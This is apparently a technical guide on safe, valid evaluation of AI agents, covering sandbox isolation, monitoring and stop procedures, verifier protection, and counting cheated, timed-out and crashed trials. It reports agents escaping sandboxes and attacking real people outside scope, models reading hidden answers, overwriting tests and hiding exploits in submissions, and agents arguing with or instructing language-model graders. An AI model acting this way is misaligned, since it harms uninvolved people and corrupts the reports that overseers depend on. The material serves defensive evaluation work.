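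In a hacking test, permitted attacks also set off ordinary alarms, so where the agent connects is a clearer signal. If the test is supposed to have no internet access, any successful connection to an outside address should set off an alarm, whatever the agent was doing. The US agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that agents have no legitimate way to reach, so any contact with one shows that a boundary has failed.

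A stop procedure has to end every parallel trial, cancel the credentials and cut the network, but keep the containers for investigators. Trials should also end if the monitor stops responding. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour by agents.

The evaluators should rehearse the procedure. In the example, they could start a dozen trials with the dummy mail server, give the stop order at a random moment and count the messages that arrive afterwards. The agent also needs a working way to stop, since one of Anthropic's incidents continued after a fault had disabled the command for abandoning the task.

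### Why a sentence in the prompt is not a control

Irregular's prompts said there was no internet access, but that statement did not block any connection. Anthropic thinks it may have made things worse by giving Claude a reason to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network settings are wrong.

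Clear instructions help, as Anthropic's replays showed, but not every time. Information about the target can have no effect. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a later AISI experiment on the July incident. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

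Evaluators should therefore state the scope in every prompt and set up the network as though the agent will ignore it. The US agencies similarly advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review.

### Testing isolation from the inside

Reading the configuration is not enough to show that a sandbox is sealed, because the mistake may be in how the runner applies it. The evaluators need to start the same container that the agent will use, with the same launch settings, and try to get out. A short script can do most of the work:

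1. Request a known website by name and by numerical address, so that a broken name lookup doesn't hide an open route.
2. Try the channels for email, name lookups and software downloads, and both versions of the internet's addressing system.
3. Try to reach the host machine, the containers of other trials and the internal address from which many cloud machines obtain credentials.
4. Run the same requests from a machine that is supposed to have access, to check that the script itself works.

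When a script inside the agent's environment tries to connect to outside systems, every attempt should fail except those on the allowlist. The evaluators can also set up their own server on the internet, have the script try to contact it, and confirm that nothing arrives. The script takes little time, so the runner can repeat it at the start of every trial and launch the agent only if every forbidden request fails.

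A script tests only the routes that its author thought of, so Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The US agencies similarly say that evaluators should use AI systems for such attacks only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

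Testing a sandbox for flaws seems worthwhile. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to the compromise of an outside system. AISI has used frontier models to search its research platform for configuration errors, and in March 2026 it published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. But these tests cover only the escape routes that someone tried. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so the monitor and the stop procedure are still necessary even when a sandbox has passed its tests.

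### What evaluators have changed since the incidents

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. It had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. These changes match the main weaknesses AISI had found in its own test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which AISI describes as a first phase.

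Anthropic has made the most specific commitments of any of the companies. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt its rules on isolation, testing, scope and monitoring, and says it follows them itself. It has also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. Its internal and external cyber evaluations have resumed.

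OpenAI promised in August to review how it handles outside testing. The review was to cover requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. The topics are sensible, but the list sets no minimum standard that an outsider could check.

Irregular disabled the evaluation with the matching company name and said it was greatly expanding manual review. It is setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment and plans to document each test's set-up with its customers. It also promised an open white paper on safe cyber evaluations, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper does not appear to have come out yet.

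### The dispute over realism

Irregular still argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access. Real attackers look up information, download tools and rent servers, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for them. A developer might then release a dangerous model because the test made it look harmless. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Insurance Journal that evaluators need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". AISI gave its agents open internet access for a similar reason.

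The objection is that the people at risk have not agreed to take part. A company that hires someone to test its security by breaking in signs a contract listing the targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping. The open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent pressured had no such agreement. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

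Some victims may not know that a test affected them. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal that "we don't really know the scale of the problem". People who don't know about a test can't object to it or protect themselves.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating internet access as a single need. An agent that needs tools can get them from a local store, and one that needs public information can often use saved pages. Realistic targets don't always require an open network either. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark, for example, tests hacking skills on real databases, mobile devices and networks with their normal defences in place and no planted weaknesses. Evaluators can install many such products on a private network.

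Saved pages still won't contain a vulnerability published this morning, and a private network has no strangers to deceive. Internet access is therefore most justified when evaluators want to know whether a model can carry out a complete attack in current conditions. It is hard to justify for an ordinary task like the customer mailing, where a dummy server provides nearly everything the test needs.

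### Staged access as a compromise

Evaluators could increase access in stages and move on only when a stage has shown that their controls work:

1. The agent works in a sealed sandbox with substitutes for every outside service.
2. It can read a short list of real websites through a gateway that refuses uploads, logins and form submissions.
3. It can change real systems that belong to the evaluators or whose owners have agreed to the test.

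Anthropic already has a simpler version of this policy for its unreleased models. Internet access is off by default, and when an outside evaluator needs it, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a trial that goes out of scope. Under the US agencies' practices, senior leaders must also be satisfied with the level of risk before an evaluation starts or resumes.

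Good behaviour at one stage is weak evidence that the next stage is safe. If an agent commits no violations in *n* independent trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean trials, the rate could therefore still be about 3%. It would take about 70,000 clean trials to rule out a rate of one in 23,500, the rate Anthropic found in its own records. An agent may also behave better or worse when it believes the environment is simulated.

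The decision to move to the next stage should depend mainly on tests of the controls. Evaluators can plant a forbidden request and check that the gateway blocks it, the monitor raises an alarm, and the stop procedure ends every trial. A new model should start at the first stage, even if its predecessor reached the last. AISI decided to allow open access when models were less capable.

Staged access is a reasonable compromise as long as the open internet is not the final stage. It is more realistic than a sealed test and addresses the objection about consent, because the agent is only supposed to change systems whose owners have agreed. It still leaves some risk to others, since an agent could find a flaw in the gateway. Evaluators also can't use it to measure how an agent would treat an unsuspecting stranger, though they can recruit people who agree in advance that an agent may try to deceive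 them at some point.

In the database example, the evaluators would run all 100 trials with the dummy mail server. If they then wanted to test the agent with a real mail provider, they could ask 50 employees to volunteer their addresses, replace the customer list with those addresses, and have the provider reject every other recipient.

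## How can the final check be protected from the run it grades?

A sealed sandbox protects people outside the test, but not a verifier that shares the agent's container. After the attack on Hugging Face, evaluators should expect some agents to look for ways to bypass the final check.

### Four ways to spoil a final check

An agent can alter the check that grades it. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, let agents write to the file system that held its tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that the password did not stop an agent from replacing the tests. An agent could therefore score 100% without doing any of the jobs. That score is the most an agent could gain from the flaw and does not measure how many agents used it.

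An agent can also read the answers. KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could find them. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task. Reading a file is harder to detect than changing it, because evaluators can find changes to a test file by comparing it with the original, while an agent that reads a file may leave no trace outside the transcript.

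An earlier check can change the state that the final check grades, even when the agent does nothing wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports this fault in τ-bench, the benchmark with a mock shop and a mock airline. τ-bench's verifier takes a fingerprint of the agent's database, then resets the database and runs the reference solution in it to produce the correct final state. It compares that state's fingerprint with the agent's. The verdict is correct, but the verifier never restores the agent's version, so any program that reads the database afterwards will get the reference solution's results instead of the agent's.

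τ-bench's own runner uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the fault does not affect it. Chen's harness graded each trial separately after the session had ended, and so it gave agents credit for the reference solution. An agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check. Across 4,320 trials, the recorded success rate was 94.3%, and the corrected rate was 65.5%.

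The error also distorted the comparison between agents, because correcting it lowered one agent's score by 24 points and another's by nearly 34. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first of four to third. Its original lead was 0.28 points, well within the margin of error, but after the correction it trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points.

Chen could not rerun the trials because the model provider offered neither working seeds nor fixed model versions. Instead, Chen replayed every recorded tool call against a clean database and graded the result. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals character for character. The 137 trials that had stopped at the step limit, and so never ran the faulty code, kept their old database verdicts. These results are strong evidence that the lower figure is right. This kind of replay requires a log of every tool call and a database that the evaluators can reset.

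Finally, state from one trial can reach the next, as with the shared mail account that let a later agent pass without sending any emails. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, developed by Zhu and colleagues, therefore includes clearing all leftover data and state between runs. A verifier that keeps earlier results in memory may also give one trial the verdict from another, even if each trial had a new container. Evaluators can check for this by grading the same trials in a different order and comparing the verdicts.

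### A sound grading sequence

Evaluators can guard against all four faults by separating the agent from the verifier and grading in this order:

1. Stop the agent and every process it started.
2. Copy the final state out of the sandbox.
3. Start the verifier in a new environment, from a clean source that the agent never had access to.
4. Grade the copy.
5. Store the verdict outside the sandbox.
6. Destroy the environment before the next trial.

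**Stopping the agent** includes stopping any background processes that would keep running after its last message. In the database example, the agent may have left a script running that retries failed records. If the script is still writing while the verifier counts rows, the verdict depends on timing. A background process could also wait for the test files to arrive and then read them. The runner should stop the whole container from outside, because a stop command inside it relies on programs that the agent could have changed. Stopping the container abruptly doesn't necessarily lose finished work, because most database programs save each completed change to disk.

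**The copy of the final state** should include only what the verifier needs. For the customer mailing, that means the database files and the messages held by the dummy mail server. A copy of the whole disk would also include every library and setting the agent had changed. The mail server should run in its own container, where the agent can deliver messages but can't edit delivered ones.

**A clean source** is a saved image or a code store that the sandbox cannot reach. The verifier uses its own database program to open the agent's files. Harbor's separate verifier sandbox allows this, provided the evaluators copy only data into it.

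The final check is harder to protect in coding tasks, because the verifier has to run the agent's program to test it. That puts the agent's code next to the tests again. Evaluators can instead run the program in a third sandbox, send it inputs, and compare its outputs with the right answers outside that sandbox. The program then never shares files or memory with the answers, which would have prevented the fault in KernelBench.

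**Grading a copy** keeps the original untouched, so evaluators can grade it again if someone disputes the result. If each check had received a fresh copy, τ-bench's missing restore would also have been harmless.

**Storing the verdict outside** means that the runner records the verdict as soon as the verifier finishes, where neither the agent nor its leftover processes can write. If the verifier cannot run, the runner should record that it did not run, instead of recording a zero.

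**Destroying the environment** includes the verifier's container as well as the agent's. Any outside test account still needs its own reset.

The sequence requires one more container per trial and time to make the copy. This overhead is trivial for 50,000 customer records but more of a burden for a running system, such as a web shop with several connected services. In that case, evaluators can take a snapshot of the whole virtual machine, start the copy on a private network, and have the verifier test it from another machine, as a customer would.

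Even when the verifier is separated from the agent, it still has to read the agent's work. If the grader is a language model, the agent can argue for a pass in its report or even include instructions to the grader. Under the checklist, such a grader must therefore resist adversarial inputs, and benchmark authors should have evidence that it is accurate and agrees with people.

### Checks while the agent is still working

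Evaluators often want to know how far an agent got as well as whether it finished. They might count the converted records every 15 minutes, or give partial credit for a correct database with no emails sent. These progress checks should also run on a copy. A check in the live environment could lock a table the agent is trying to write to, add test records that the final check counts as errors, or leave files that reveal what the verifier looks for. The runner can pause the container, take a snapshot, let the agent continue, and examine the snapshot elsewhere.

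Telling the agent the results creates a separate problem. The final check is a held-out test, meaning the agent has not seen the test cases while working, so a pass is evidence that the solution also works on cases the agent couldn't prepare for. Each time the agent submits an attempt and learns the result, it gains information about those cases, and a later pass becomes weaker evidence.

An agent that can keep submitting until something passes may succeed by luck. If each wrong solution has a 5% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong solutions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Detailed feedback is worse, because an agent that learns how many records are correct after each attempt can keep whichever changes raise the count without understanding the old address format.

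Agents can also use submissions to attack the test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to one task, and the exploits revealed information about the hidden tests. Running the verifier in a separate container does not prevent this if the agent's program can access the tests and the agent can see the program's output.

Evaluators can fix this by giving the agent a separate practice test. In the example, they could supply 500 correctly converted records and let the agent compare its work with them any number of times. The final check would use other records and run once, after the agent has stopped. If repeated submissions are part of the job, as they are for many programmers, evaluators should report how many the agent made and base the score on cases that never produced feedback.

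Evaluators can themselves make a test unreliable by adjusting the agent harness after every run to raise the final score. This fits the harness to the test's cases, just more slowly than an agent would.

### Wrong verdicts from a verifier that nobody touched

Even a protected verifier can grade runs incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues built their checklist around the two conditions described earlier, task validity and outcome validity, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

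An agent that does nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The benchmark includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the verifier counts these as solved if the database stays the same. An agent that never reads the request therefore passes, just like one that looks up the rules and refuses. The verifier could separate the two by also requiring the agent to tell the customer why the change isn't possible.

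CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications, had two faulty checks. Each tested for a sign that usually accompanies a successful attack, but agents could produce the sign without one. The first check searched the database log for a certain command and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared, even if it had never run. This inflated performance by 32.5 points. The second was supposed to detect whether the agent had made the application contact a forbidden server, but the agent could contact that server directly. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues say their checklist reduced the benchmark's overestimate by 33 points in all. The separate figures add up to more, possibly because some trials benefited from both faults.

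Other verifiers are too strict. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe software that connects more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor, and a set of difficult tasks drawn from them. To enter the set, a task had to be well defined, genuinely hard, and free of loopholes that would let an agent exploit the verifier. The selection went through several stages:

| Stage | Tasks left |
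|---|---|
| Tasks from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Three leading models succeed in at most a third of trials | 1,311 |
| An AI auditor checks the instruction, the verifier and the source of the difficulty | 307 |
| Human reviewers repeat the audit, and a senior panel chooses the best | 100 |
| At least two senior reviewers look for wrong passes and wrong failures, then repair or drop tasks | 82 |

The human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. In one task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the verifier required exact log messages that the instruction never mentioned. A verifier in CRustBench, where agents translate programs between languages, rejected correct translations whose internal interfaces differed from the reference solution's. In four tasks from GAIA2, the verifier waited for simulated events that the connecting software never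 triggered, so every trial timed out whatever the agent did.

The one-third figure is weak evidence of how common exploitable verifiers are. If agents can easily cheat on a task, it looks easy because many of them pass it, so the filter for hard tasks would remove it before any person saw it. Overly strict verifiers are therefore likely to be overrepresented in the remaining sample.

An audit for exploitable grading should therefore start with tasks that agents pass surprisingly often. Zhu and colleagues found the forbidden-server fault in CVE-Bench after agents repeatedly passed that check in mock runs. They also suggest looking for agents that fail easy tasks but solve difficult ones, which can indicate a shortcut.

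### Testing the verifier before release

Chen argues that benchmark authors treat the verifier as the definition of success and so never test it, although it is software and can have bugs like any other. Evaluators can begin with four submissions whose correct verdict they already know:

| Submission | In the database example | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
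| Reference solution | The engineer's script | Pass | The task is unsolvable, or the verifier is too strict |
| Empty | The agent stops at once | Fail | The verifier rewards doing nothing |
| Trivial | 50,000 blank rows and a message saying "done" | Fail | The verifier checks only the form of the result |
| Deliberately wrong | A correct conversion, except that 200 records have town and postcode swapped | Fail | The verifier misses realistic mistakes |

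The deliberately wrong submission is the most informative of these if it's nearly right. Evaluators should make several, each with one mistake a real agent might make, such as emailing one customer twice. They should also write a second correct solution that works differently from the reference and check that it passes, which would have exposed the CRustBench fault.

On some tasks the right response is to change nothing, so an empty submission passes unless the verifier also looks for an explanation. Where evaluators can't fix this, the checklist suggests publishing the scores of trivial agents beside those of real agents as a partial remedy. If an agent that does nothing scores 38%, for example, readers can see that a real agent scoring 35% did worse than that.

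These submissions test the verdict but not what the verifier does to its surroundings. Chen's audit adds five rules for that:

- Grading must not change the state that the verifier grades.
- Grading the same trial twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which the verifier grades trials must not affect the verdicts.
- If the verifier crashes partway through, it must restore the state and report the error.
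- After the session ends, the environment must still hold what the agent left there.

Grading a finished trial twice would have caught the τ-bench fault immediately, and so would comparing the database before and after the session closes. Neither check needs a model or a person, so Chen recommends running both automatically whenever someone changes the harness.

Chen then tested the checks by fault injection, deliberately breaking the verifier to see whether they would detect it. The experiment used seven kinds of defect in 21 versions, including a verifier that always passes and one that ignores the database. Chen tried every version on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and on a small artificial task set. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the broken verifier behaved measurably differently from the sound one, and the checks caught 54 of these. The checks raised no false alarms on the repaired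 verifier.

The three misses were the same defect in each setting, a verifier that hides its own internal errors. The rule about crashes applies only when an error is visible, so the check recorded "not applicable". Evaluators should treat an unexpected "not applicable" as a warning and find out why the check didn't run.

The 95% detection rate was measured only on defects that Chen wrote, and real bugs may be harder to catch. The method also failed to transfer to a second benchmark. That benchmark produces the reference solution's end state only inside its own run, so an outside tester has nothing to compare the verifier's result with. Benchmark authors could fix this by letting evaluators generate that end state separately.

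### What the tests miss

Known submissions cover only the mistakes that their writers thought of. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs whose tests people checked by hand, still accepts some wrong repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks without a correct repair. Those errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Some benchmarks need corrections long after release for this sort of reason, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 is one such corrected version.

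A fixed submission, such as 50,000 blank rows, also tests the verifier only for a weakness someone has already thought of, while an agent can spend hours looking for others. Evaluators can test for this by asking a capable agent to obtain a pass without doing the work, in a sealed sandbox and under close supervision. If the agent fails, that is weak evidence of safety, because a newer model may succeed. Evaluators should also read the transcripts of unexpected passes during the real evaluation.

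Faults can also depend on how the trials run. A verifier that works correctly on one trial at a time may mix up files when a dozen trials finish together, so the four submissions should go through the real runner in parallel and in random order.

### What to report when agents cheated

Even with these precautions, some agents will get past the check in ways the evaluators did not intend. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the score can then depend on a decision by the evaluators. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness.

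METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of cheated trials | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in the same trials. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the point where the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, that point depends heavily on the longest tasks, and only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Reclassifying a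 handful of trials can therefore change the estimate substantially.

Counting cheated trials as failures measures how often the agent does the work as instructed. This may understate the agent's ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheated trials as successes measures how often the agent passes by any means, which is weak evidence of skill at the task.

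Discarding the cheated trials assumes that they would otherwise have turned out like the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. With cheating counted as failure, the interval was 5 to 40 hours.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

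All three methods wrongly count a trial as a success when the model cheats and nobody detects it. The detected rate of cheating depends on how hard the evaluators look. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions improvements to the automated monitors METR uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. METR also believes the prompts in the agent harness and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A higher detected rate could therefore reflect better monitoring, different prompts or a less honest model.

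In the database example, suppose 60 of 100 trials passed and the transcripts show cheating in six of the passing trials. The success rate is 54% if the evaluators count the six as failures, 57.4% (54/94) if they discard them, and 60% if they count them as successes. The gap is far smaller than METR's because a simple pass rate does not depend on a few long tasks. The evaluators should use 54% as the main figure, since the agent did not do what the instruction asked in those six trials. They should report the other two figures beside it, along with their definition of cheating, the number of cases on each task, and how they found them.

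That advice assumes the instruction prohibited the shortcut, or that any reasonable reader would have understood it was off limits. If an agent used the converted copy left in a backup folder and nothing told it not to, the fault is in the task. The evaluators should then remove the copy and rerun the trials.

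## How should timeouts and crashes be counted?

A pass rate depends on the verifier's verdicts and on what evaluators do with trials that never got a normal verdict. There can be a lot of these trials. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, compared eight agents on 768 scored runs. Infrastructure failures cut short another 341 runs, mostly because calls to a model provider kept failing.

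### One ending for every trial

Suppose the evaluators schedule the customer-database task 200 times. Each trial gets exactly one ending from a list they wrote in advance:

| Ending | How to recognise it | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The agent stopped by itself and the verifier accepted the work | 90 |
| Wrong answer | The agent stopped by itself and the verifier rejected the work | 40 |
| Timeout | The runner stopped the agent at the time limit | 34 (4 pass when graded) |
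| Agent-caused crash | Something the agent did ended the trial | 12 |
| Infrastructure failure before the run | The test equipment broke before the agent's first command | 14 |
| Infrastructure failure during the run | A machine or provider failed after the first command | 7 |
| Verifier failure | The agent finished, but a fault in the verifier prevented a verdict | 3 |
| **Total** | | **200** |

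The verifier is part of the test equipment, so the last three endings count as infrastructure failures, 24 in total. Four timeouts pass because the agent had already converted every record and sent every email, and was rereading its work when the hour ran out.

The number of trials counted must match the number scheduled, not the number of result files. If the runner writes a file only after grading, a container that never started leaves no file, and its trial drops out of the denominator even though nobody decided to exclude it. In a run of 200 trials, evaluators can prevent this by listing all 200 before the first one starts and checking afterwards that each has a recorded outcome.

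When a trial seems to have ended in two ways, a workable convention is to record the earliest event that made further work impossible. For example, suppose the agent causes a crash by deleting a system file after 20 minutes, and the runner waits for a reply until the one-hour limit. The log shows a timeout, but the trial ended with the crash.

### Three rates and a range

The agent passed 94 trials, counting the four timeouts. The evaluators could report any of these rates:

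| What they count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All scheduled trials | 94/200 | 47.0% |
| All except infrastructure failures | 94/176 | 53.4% |
| Only trials in which the agent stopped by itself and got a verdict | 90/130 | 69.2% |

The 69.2% figure is how often the agent is right when it says it has finished. That may interest a user who can see when a run stopped before finishing, but it is not a success rate, because it excludes 42 timeouts and crashes in which the agent failed to do the job.

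Nobody knows how the 24 broken trials would have turned out. The agent would have passed 94 of 200 trials (47.0%) if all of them had failed, and 118 (59.0%) if all of them had passed. With *S* passes, *U* unknown outcomes and *N* scheduled trials, the pass rate lies between *S*/*N* and (*S* + *U*)/*N*. These bounds hold regardless of why the trials broke. The 69.2% figure is above the upper bound, so no set of outcomes for the broken trials could have produced it.

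The bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing outcomes. A result based on 200 trials also varies by chance, by about 7 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Allowing for both gives a range of roughly 40% to 66%.

Missing trials can also change a ranking. Suppose a second agent passes 104 trials and loses four to infrastructure failures. It leads the first agent by 52.0% to 47.0% over all scheduled trials, but trails by 53.1% to 53.4% if the evaluators exclude trials lost to infrastructure failures. Its bounds, 52.0% to 54.0%, lie inside the first agent's, so the evaluators cannot tell from these trials which agent is better.

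*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) applied this kind of bound to 2,025 scores from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. Interrupted or restarted attempts affected 44 of those scores, and 45 attempts had stopped without recording a reason. When each affected score was allowed to take any value from 0 to 100, the improvement on held-out games lay between −0.21 and 6.46 points, so doubt about some 2% of the scores left open whether there was any improvement.

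### Why dropping trials biases the score

Leaving out broken trials doesn't bias the pass rate if they would have passed as often as the others. Let *m* be the share of trials left out, *p* the pass rate among the remaining trials, and *q* the rate at which the missing trials would have passed. The reported rate is then too high by *m*(*p* − *q*). In the example, *m* is 12% and *p* is 53.4%. If only a fifth of the missing trials would have passed, the true rate is 49.4%, 4 points below the reported rate.

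The missing trials often differ from the rest because some tasks put more strain on the equipment. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can manage changing workloads, 36 of 1,345 trial records had no score because the run stopped before grading. Of those, 31 were among the 665 trials in one of the six settings, where agents worked through heavy workloads one task at a time. The medium-workload version of that setting lost none of its 223 trials.

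Such a pattern can inflate a score even if the agent has no influence on the failures. Suppose an agent passes 80% of trials with a small database and 30% with a large one, and the evaluators run 100 of each, so the fair average is 55%. If 40 of the large-database containers fail to start, the agent passes 80 small trials and 18 of the remaining 60 large ones, which gives 98/160, or 61.3%. Averaging within each task first, and then across tasks, restores the 55%. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark of 200 tasks that agents carry out while other work is still running, averages its scores this way.

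Averaging by task does not help when the failures depend on the agent. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of all failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were timeouts, but the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Imagine two agents that each fail 50 of 100 trials, with 9 timeouts for one and 34 for the other. Dropping the timeouts would raise the first agent's pass rate from 50% to 54.9% and the second's to 75.8%. The slower agent would seem far better, although both did the job equally often. (The real harnesses ran different sets of models, so the two percentages do not isolate the effect of the harness.)

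### How retries raise a score

If the agent caused a crash, rerunning the trial has the same effect on the score as dropping it, even though rerunning looks fairer because it produces a real result.

Restarting crashed trials until every trial has a score can inflate an agent's pass rate. Suppose an agent passes 45% of its attempts, fails 45% and crashes in 10%. In 100 trials, 45 pass and 10 crash on average. When the runner restarts those 10, an average of 4.5 pass and one crashes again. If it keeps restarting crashes, the expected number of passes is 45 + 4.5 + 0.45 + …, or 45/0.9 = 50. The evaluators report 50%, but a user who gives the agent one attempt will get a correct result only 45% of the time. Another agent that passes 48% of attempts and never crashes would rank lower, even though it is the better choice for that user.

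With a pass chance *p* and a crash chance *c*, unlimited retries produce a reported pass rate of *p*/(1 − *c*). Capping retries makes little difference to this bias, since one retry per trial already gives 49.5%. However, a cap prevents endless retries from hiding a permanent fault.

Retries can bias a score even if the provider really was at fault. Suppose half of an agent's trials are short and pass, half are long and fail, and an outage interrupts a fifth of the long ones. Of 100 trials, 50 pass, 40 fail and 10 are interrupted. All 10 would have failed, but each rerun has an even chance of being short and passing. Rerunning interrupted trials until all 100 have a score gives an average pass rate of 50/90, or 55.6%, when the agent's true rate is 50%.

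Evaluators can avoid this by resuming an interrupted trial from where it stopped. *Accelerate Bench* fills some of its slots with resumed trials and others with new runs. Resuming requires a saved copy of both the environment and the harness's memory, which many runners do not keep.

*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary digital work for users, has the most permissive retry policy of the benchmarks discussed here. It ran 23 agents on 77 tasks. If a timeout or execution failure interrupted an attempt, the evaluators excluded it and tried again until one run finished without interruption. The scores therefore measure the quality of an agent's work when it finishes. They are little help in estimating how often a user would get a finished result on the first attempt, and frequent timeouts do not lower an agent's score.

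The opposite mistake is to rerun trials that already have a valid score. If the evaluators ran the 45% agent twice and kept the better result, it would pass 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, of the time. *Async-RBench* allows a rerun only after a documented infrastructure fault, never because of a low score, and the new run replaces the old one under the same settings. *Accelerate Bench* counted only the three most recent valid runs for each agent and task, which left 65 valid runs out of its score. This rule doesn't depend on the scores, but it prevents bias only if nobody looks at them before ordering another run.

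Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, leaves retries off by default, and an error in any one trial makes the whole evaluation fail, according to *inspect eval-retry*. Evaluators who want retries must choose how many to allow. *Handling Errors* says the log then keeps the original errors beside the final result. It also warns about retries and "distribution shift", which means a change in the mix of trials that reach the score.

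### The same trials under four real rules

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents on 12 system administration jobs, such as recovering a crashed database or repairing a storage cluster, and gave each agent three attempts at each job. Whether a failed attempt counts depends mainly on when the failure occurs. If the environment fails to start or the agent fails to load, the runner tries again without recording a score. Once the agent can act, the attempt counts. The verifier still runs after a timeout or an abnormal exit and grades whatever state the agent left.

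If the agent has cut off the network or damaged the machine, it loses points for every check that fails as a result. If the damage stops the verifier from running, the attempt gets zero. An agent therefore can't get a second chance by breaking its environment, and evaluators rarely have to argue about who was at fault. The rule's weakness is that a provider outage halfway through an attempt counts against an agent that didn't cause it. With 36 attempts per agent, each attempt lost to an outage lowers the rate of perfect completion by up to 2.8 percentage points.

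*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) divides failures by cause instead. Its 555 tasks involve customer records, with a language model playing the customer. The benchmark excludes infrastructure failures from the denominator, including cases where the language model that grades the replies breaks down or returns an invalid verdict. It keeps failures caused by the agent in the denominator, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It also keeps timeouts in once a person has confirmed that the agent was making no progress. Beside each score, the paper reports scored coverage, the share of scheduled tasks with a valid verdict.

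In the first round, all 16 systems had a verdict on all 555 tasks, so the rule for counting missing verdicts changed nothing. In the third round, three systems were each missing a verdict on one task. Claude Opus 5, one of the three, passed 465 of 554, or 83.9%. Counting the missing task as a failure would give 83.8%. The choice of rule barely matters when so few verdicts are missing, and getting that level of coverage is more useful than any later correction.

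The Terminal-Bench 2.1 analysis had a much larger gap. Buchanan and colleagues wanted to know how trials end, so they kept only passes, completed wrong answers and timeouts. This excluded about 27% of the trials they started from, including provider interruptions, login errors and sandbox crashes. Such a filter helps avoid blaming the agent for failures it didn't cause, but it also removes a genuine failure if an agent crashes its own sandbox and the runner logs a sandbox crash.

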